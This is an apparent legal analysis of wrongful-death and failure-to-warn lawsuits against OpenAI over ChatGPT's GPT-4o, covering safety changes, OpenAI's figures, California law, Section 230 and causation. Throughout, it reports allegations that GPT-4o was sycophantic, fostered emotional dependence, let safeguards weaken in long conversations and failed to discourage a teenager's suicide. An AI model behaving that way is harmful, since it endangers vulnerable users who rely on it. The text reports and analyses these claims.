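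OpenAI also admitted in the post that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of a message, so the system failed to block content it should have blocked. It said that it had historically defined one ideal behavior for all users, and had added protections for known minors only as ChatGPT grew. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it called such cases rare.

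OpenAI said that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, which contradicts the Raines' claim that it designed GPT-4o to hold users' attention. It also said that human reviewers could refer threats against other people to the police, but that it did not refer self-harm cases because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Privacy is a serious argument against compulsory alerts, but it does not justify withholding a general warning, which reveals nothing about any user.

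In their negligence claim, the Raines use OpenAI's admission about long conversations to argue that the company should have warned people that its protections weakened. Elsewhere, their law firm, Edelson PC, calls the explanation a "distraction" from OpenAI's decision to drop its refusal rule, and says that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. These arguments are in tension, although both problems could have existed. If the safeguards were missing from the start, a warning about long conversations would have described only part of the danger.

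More than four months after Adam died, the post made public much of the information that the Raines say was missing. It was still a weak warning, because few people read a company's blog before using its app.

### Changes from September 2025 onward

On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month and said the company would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. Rerouting changes the answers a user gets but does not warn anyone.

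OpenAI released the parental controls at the end of September. They let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and receive an alert if the system detects signs that the teenager may be in distress. The alerts respond to the Raines' complaint that nobody told them about Adam's messages. The controls do less to address their failure-to-warn claim, because a parent and teenager must first link their accounts, and a parent who has never heard of the risk has little reason to do so.

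OpenAI also announced age prediction in September 2025 and began introducing it widely in January 2026. The software uses signs such as account activity to estimate whether someone is under 18, and applies stricter settings if so, but it does not notify parents. It would help most with teenagers who hide their age. If ChatGPT had stored Adam's age, that was not the problem in his case.

On 14 October 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and that this had made it worse for many users who had no such problems. He said the company had since been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax the restrictions in most cases. He also promised a version that behaved more like what people had enjoyed about GPT-4o. The Raines added the post to their complaint as evidence that OpenAI still put engagement ahead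 of safety.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying users within days after many complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after giving about two weeks' notice and saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This ended ChatGPT users' exposure to the model, but the notice did not describe any danger.

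Two weeks later, OpenAI announced a trusted contact feature in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). It would let adults choose someone to be notified when they might need support. Brooks has asked the court to order something similar. Like the parental alerts, the feature tells another person about a user without telling the user anything more about ChatGPT.

A later change in 2026 deals with danger that builds up over time. ChatGPT now uses safety summaries, short notes that give the model relevant context about earlier risk. These also work without users seeing them. OpenAI reported that the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The summaries may correct GPT-4o's alleged tendency to assume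 that each new question had an innocent purpose.

OpenAI's break reminders, introduced in August 2025, come closer to a warning than most of these changes because they appear on screen during long sessions. But they suggest a break without explaining that long sessions can weaken the safeguards.

### What the October 2025 figures measure

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5 had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also estimated how many users showed signs of distress. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, for instance by writing ideal replies or rating the model's answers.

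| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Drop in substandard replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Drop in undesired replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, August's GPT-5 to updated GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

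The test scores and the drop in the first column cover other mental-health conversations as well as those involving psychosis and mania. The 0.15% figure for suicide refers to conversations with explicit signs of planning or intent.

OpenAI's headline claim compares the update with the 15 August version of GPT-5, which was a different model from the one Adam used. OpenAI used real conversations to estimate the reduction in replies that fell short of its own definitions of good behavior, but did not measure whether fewer people came to harm. The clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o is more relevant to the lawsuits, and it found smaller improvements of 39% to 52%. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of ratings.

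OpenAI used language models to grade the safety tests it published alongside the post. It chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails in everyday use. On a new set of difficult long conversations, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. That result suggests that, at least by October, the company could test for and reduce the weakness it had admitted in August.

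In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the October rate for suicidal planning or intent still held, it would apply to about 1.35 million of them each week. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change significantly. The figures cover people who were in distress while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. They make it hard for OpenAI to claim now that such users are too rare to plan for, but they don't establish what it knew in spring 2025.

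### What California now requires chatbots to disclose

California passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think it was human
- disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, including referrals to crisis services
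- tell users they know to be minors that the chatbot is an AI, and remind them of this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, along with a suggestion to take a break

The law probably covers ChatGPT. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. ChatGPT's memory and conversational style fit that description. The law exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a general tool, but people use it for more than work.

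SB 243 came too late to govern Adam's conversations, and its disclosures would have met only part of the Raines' demands. The notice about minors is a product warning, but it doesn't have to explain why a chatbot might be unsuitable for them. None of the disclosures mentions emotional dependency or safeguards that weaken. Adam was averaging 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, so the law might have produced one reminder on a typical day, and only if he talked without a long break.

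The rules for minors also depend on whether the operator knows a user is a minor, and courts may have to decide whether an age-prediction estimate counts as knowledge. People injured by a violation can sue for damages. The law leaves other legal duties in place, so an operator that gives every required notice can still face a failure-to-warn claim.

### Using later changes as evidence

Under section 1151 of California's Evidence Code, plaintiffs cannot use safety measures taken after an event to prove negligence or other culpable conduct. Otherwise a company might hesitate to fix a danger for fear of helping the people suing it. The rule limits how the Raines can use the parental controls and model updates as evidence for their negligence claims.

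California treats strict liability claims differently. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the plaintiff blamed a road accident on a vehicle's aluminum gearbox, and the manufacturer later switched to iron. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the switch. It reasoned that strict liability does not depend on culpable conduct, and that a mass producer would be foolish to risk more injuries and lawsuits by leaving a defect in place. In *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing* (1984), the court applied the same approach to a warning added by a manufacturer after an accident.

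The Raines could therefore offer the later changes to support their strict liability claims, for instance to show that safer designs were possible. The judge could tell jurors not to use this evidence to decide whether OpenAI was negligent, and could exclude it if it would be unfairly prejudicial. If the court decides that strict liability does not apply to ChatGPT, the Raines can no longer rely on *Ault*. They could still try to use the changes for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness who says that a safeguard was impossible.

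The Raines may find the August admission easier to use as evidence than the changes. OpenAI said that safety training can degrade, which describes how its models worked, and the Raines can argue that describing a problem is not a measure to fix it. OpenAI can reply that the statement was part of an announcement of safety improvements.

Section 1151 covers only measures taken after the event in question. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in late April 2025, after Adam's death but before the conversations that allegedly harmed Brooks in May and before Zane Shamblin died in July. Brooks and the Shamblins can therefore use the withdrawal to argue that OpenAI was negligent, but the Raines may not be able to.

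## The disputes that will decide the warning claims

Judge Schulman can decide, as questions of law, whether ChatGPT is a product and whether free-speech law or Section 230 protects OpenAI. Section 230 is the US statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. Jurors would normally decide what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o's dangers and whether a warning would have changed anything.

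### Is ChatGPT a product or a service?

The families' strict liability claims depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The company has also told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. The Raines say GPT-4o is a product OpenAI designed and distributed to the public.

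The families' closest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about design features, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the app. Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal, and the parties later settled, so no higher court has reviewed her reasoning. Her ruling applied Florida law and decided only that the claims could go forward.

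Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court had reached the opposite conclusion about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in October 2023. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), she rejected all of the young users' product liability claims, including both failure-to-warn claims. The table lists her reasons alongside the arguments each side could make about ChatGPT.

| Kuhl's reason | OpenAI's possible argument | The families' possible reply |
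|---|---|---|
| The platforms are neither tangible nor comparable to tangible goods | Nor is ChatGPT | California courts have applied strict liability to electricity and navigation charts |
| Algorithms tailor the experience to each user | ChatGPT writes a new reply to every message | Everyone used the same GPT-4o, with the same alleged flaws |
| Users want such different things that no ordinary expectation exists | People use ChatGPT for homework, code and company | No user expects it to encourage suicide |
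| Each company deals directly with its users, as service providers do | OpenAI runs ChatGPT for its account holders | Makers of ordinary goods also sell directly to customers |

Kuhl's reasoning fits ChatGPT fairly well. She accepted that each platform applied a common algorithm to all its users but still found users' experiences too individual for product law. This weakens the families' argument that everyone used the same GPT-4o. She also gave no weight to what companies call their platforms, so OpenAI's preference for the word "service" should not count for much either.

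The families can cite the law on navigation charts to argue around Kuhl's ruling. In *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), a California appeal court applied strict liability to a printed chart that omitted the highest land near an airport. Kuhl distinguished that case partly because the social media plaintiffs could not blame inaccurate content without triggering Section 230. The Raines can blame the content of ChatGPT's replies because OpenAI's own model wrote them. But OpenAI can cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which readers fell ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms and a federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product.

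The answer may therefore depend on which danger OpenAI failed to warn about. Emotional dependence allegedly came from design choices such as memory and sycophancy, which resemble the features in *Garcia*. Harmful advice in a particular reply looks more like the contents of the mushroom book. In November 2023, a federal judge handling similar social media suits took a comparable approach, asking whether each disputed feature was a product. California procedure helps the families because a demurrer cannot remove only part of a claim, so one valid product theory would let the whole strict liability claim survive one.

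Even if ChatGPT is a service, the negligent failure-to-warn claim could survive. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care, whether or not they sell a product. Kuhl relied on this rule to let the social media plaintiffs' general negligence claim continue. She rejected their negligent failure-to-warn claim in 2023 because they had based it on product law, but left open whether they could bring it on another basis.

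They tried again, and Kuhl rejected the new version in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2024) because it contained no facts, but she let them amend it. By November 2025, a young woman known as K.G.M. had a negligent failure-to-warn claim ready for trial, and in March 2026 a jury found for her against Meta and YouTube. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) asked whether "a reasonable platform designer or operator" would have warned users. The question closely follows California's model instruction for product makers but does not require a product.

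The Raines may need to make a similar change, since they wrote their negligence count in the language of product liability. The K.G.M. verdict shows that such a claim can win before a California jury, but neither the verdict nor Judge Kuhl's ruling on products binds Judge Schulman, because Kuhl and Schulman are both trial judges. A decision by the California Court of Appeal or Supreme Court would settle the question much more firmly.

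### Do free-speech law and Section 230 protect OpenAI?

Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She left open whether the output was speech, how much protection it would have if it were, and whether that protection would defeat a claim over missing warnings.

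OpenAI's most useful California precedent is probably *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a suit blaming song lyrics for a young man's suicide. The Court of Appeal held that the First Amendment barred the claim because the music was neither intended nor likely to bring about listeners' imminent suicide. OpenAI can say it never intended ChatGPT to harm anyone. The Raines can answer that a recording reaches the general public, while ChatGPT was replying to one teenager who had told it he was suicidal. It is unclear whose intention would count, since no OpenAI employee wrote the replies.

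The families can also cite *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station offered prizes to listeners who raced across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey, and a driver died in a crash caused by the contest. The California Supreme Court held the station liable and said that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury merely because words caused it.

Unlike those two cases, *Bill v. Superior Court* (1982) concerned a missing warning. Someone had shot a moviegoer outside a theater showing a violent film. The Court of Appeal worried that a duty to warn would discourage filmmakers from choosing certain subjects, and found no such duty. But it said the state might sometimes require a warning about how people could foreseeably react to protected speech. That leaves more room for the Raines' warning claims than for a claim that ChatGPT should never have discussed suicide.

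OpenAI could object that a compulsory warning forces it to speak. The US Supreme Court said in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) that it did not question the legality of long-accepted health and safety warnings, or of factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. A notice that safeguards can weaken in long conversations would fit that description if the evidence supports it. OpenAI could more easily dispute a notice that ChatGPT causes psychological dependence.

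AI companies may also rely on Section 230, which says that an online service may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from another content provider. The statute defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Users supply the videos they post on YouTube, whereas OpenAI's model composed the answers to Adam's questions.

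OpenAI could argue that the model only rearranges other people's writing in response to a user's instructions. This argument is weak for a reply about a particular teenager's feelings about his mother, because no website or book contained that reply. It would be stronger if ChatGPT had quoted a web page. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not protect text generated by AI, although remarks at a hearing have no legal force.

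A failure-to-warn claim might survive even if the law treated ChatGPT's replies as other people's content. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a federal appeals court let a woman sue a networking website for failing to warn her that attackers used it to find victims. Her claim depended on what the company allegedly knew and did not require it to remove anything its users had posted. The Raines could likewise argue that OpenAI should have told users what it knew about GPT-4o.

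Kuhl has rejected both defenses in K.G.M.'s case, most recently when she upheld the $6 million verdict in June 2026, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that Meta says it expects to win on appeal and that Google also plans to appeal. The appeals may clarify when a company can be liable for a platform's design, but they are unlikely to settle how Section 230 applies to text that a company's own model writes, because the posts in K.G.M.'s case came from other people. The Florida shooting suits could produce an earlier ruling on chatbots and free speech, since a victim's widow has argued there that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

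### What could OpenAI have known before April 2025?

Two sets of public documents show what OpenAI had noticed about emotional dependence before Adam died. Its withdrawal of a sycophantic update in late April 2025 and its August admission about long conversations both came after his death, so they cannot by themselves prove what it knew while he was alive.

In August 2024, a month before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly, OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card*, which included a passage on emotional reliance. During early testing, OpenAI had seen people use language that might indicate a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company said these cases appeared benign but that it needed to study the effects over longer periods. It also said people might form social relationships with the AI and feel less need for human contact, which could help lonely people but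 might affect healthy relationships.

This is good evidence that OpenAI had identified dependence as a possible danger by August 2024. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew at the May launch, because outside testers worked on the model from March until late June and the card does not date their observations. The passage also did not mention suicide, and it focused on GPT-4o's voice features, while the Raines' complaint mainly concerns written messages. OpenAI might argue that publishing the card disclosed the risk, but a technical report was unlikely to reach a teenager using ChatGPT for homework.

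OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two related studies on 21 March 2025, three weeks before Adam's death. In one, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues followed 981 adults for four weeks, randomly assigning them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

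The voice versions at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, and reported more problematic use. The researchers did not control how long people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. They also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

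For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe, Ahmad and colleagues used software to analyze more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional content and surveyed over 4,000 users. Very heavy users again showed more signs of dependence. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

These studies would support a warning that some heavy users may become dependent on ChatGPT. They do not show that it causes or worsens suicidal thinking, because neither study measured that. The trial enrolled no minors, and its participants averaged about five minutes a day, far less than Adam. OpenAI could fairly say that such results were too preliminary to count as generally accepted science, which strict liability requires. The Raines could reply that a careful company would have warned heavy users before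 the science was settled, which may be enough for negligence.

They can also point to *Garcia*, which Megan Garcia filed in October 2024. Her complaint was an allegation, not a scientific finding, but it publicly linked a chatbot to a teenager's suicide six months before Adam died. OpenAI would have a hard time arguing that nobody in the industry had considered the possibility.

One dispute is how closely the danger that OpenAI knew about must match the harm that followed. Judge Seeborg touched on this in his April 2026 ruling on the suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Seeborg said failure to warn depends on what a defendant knew or should have known about a risk, and that the risk of Soelberg harming himself may differ from the risk of him harming his mother.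 Seeborg was deciding only whether to dismiss or pause the suit in favor of a state case, so he did not rule on whether OpenAI knew of either risk.

On that reasoning, knowledge of emotional dependence would not by itself prove knowledge of a suicide risk. The Raines would need evidence connecting the two, which is most likely to be found in OpenAI's internal records. Test reports, user complaints and counts of flagged conversations could show whether staff had seen dependent users become suicidal before April 2025. Emails could show when OpenAI first saw the results of the MIT studies. If the records contain no such evidence, the families will have to rely on experts to say what OpenAI should have discovered.

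### Would a warning have changed the outcome?

Some states presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, so the maker must prove otherwise. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001), a federal court found that California does not. Victoria Motus sued Pfizer after her husband took its antidepressant Zoloft and died by suicide, alleging that the company had failed to warn that the drug could increase the risk of suicide. She lost because she had no evidence that a stronger warning would have changed his doctor's decision to prescribe it. The Raines face a similar burden, although no doctor decided whether Adam would use ChatGPT.

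A more recent case, *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), may help the Raines. It concerned a device for electroconvulsive therapy, which treats severe depression with electric currents. The California Supreme Court said a patient could prove causation by showing that her doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment. If courts applied this test outside medicine, the Raines could argue about what a prudent user would have done, without having to reconstruct Adam's own thinking. OpenAI would answer that the test was designed for patients deciding whether to accept a treatment.

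K.G.M.'s case shows what evidence can get this question to a jury. Meta pointed out that she had not read Instagram's terms of service, and both companies argued that no warning would have changed her behavior. K.G.M. relied on an expert who recommended large, prominent warnings, and on her mother, who had learned of the dangers from a television program. Her mother testified that if she had known earlier, she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone". Kuhl ruled in Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) that a jury should decide whether a warning would have helped. The jury found that the failure to warn was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm.

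Adam's parents could give similar testimony, but jurors may discount it because grieving parents will believe they would have acted on a warning. Evidence of how they responded to other risks, such as whether they restricted other apps after hearing about dangers, would be more convincing. Data on how people respond to warnings in ChatGPT could also help either side.

Even if the Raines show that a warning would have mattered, OpenAI can argue that Adam's suicide was an independent act that broke the chain of causation. The leading California case is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a man's family alleged that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated him until he killed himself. The Court of Appeal set different rules for intentional and negligent conduct:

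- If a defendant intended to cause serious mental distress, and this was a substantial factor in the suicide, the defendant can be liable even without intending the death.
- If a defendant was only negligent, the suicide breaks the chain when the person understood what they were doing and could have controlled the impulse. The defendant can be liable if the negligence caused a mental condition that made the impulse uncontrollable.

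The rule for intentional conduct fits the Raines' case poorly. They allege that OpenAI knowingly weakened its safeguards to keep people using ChatGPT, which is different from intending to distress users. Under the negligence rule, OpenAI could use Adam's weeks of planning to argue that he understood his actions. The Raines would probably need a psychiatrist to explain how someone can plan a suicide and still be unable to resist the impulse. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts would make it harder to show that ChatGPT caused this inability, though they could help explain why he was especially vulnerable.

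The Raines can also argue that if OpenAI should have warned users about suicide, it seems odd to excuse the company because a suicide then happened. This helps show that the death was foreseeable, but it may not be enough, because the rule in *Tate* also depends on whether the person could control the suicidal impulse. No California court has settled how that rule applies to a chatbot maker accused of failing to warn.

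OpenAI can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, 24, died by suicide after pastors counseled him, and his parents said the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counselors who are not therapists have no general duty to prevent suicide, even when they can foresee it. The court worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering help. OpenAI could argue that it owed Adam no greater duty than the pastors owed Nally.

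The comparison with *Nally* helps OpenAI more against the claim that it should have called Adam's parents than against the warning claims. The *Nally* family mainly blamed the pastors for failing to rescue their son from an existing danger. The Raines say that OpenAI created or worsened the danger and then concealed it. Kuhl drew a similar distinction in the social media cases. She relied on the companies' duty to take care in their own conduct and did not decide whether they had a special duty to protect users. If the evidence shows only that ChatGPT failed to stop Adam, *Nally* will be a serious obstacle.

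Brooks, Irwin and Madden do not have to overcome the rules on suicide, because all three survived. They can also testify about what they would have done if warned, and OpenAI's lawyers can cross-examine them. A jury could therefore judge more directly in their cases whether a warning would have worked, though mainly for delusions and dependence.
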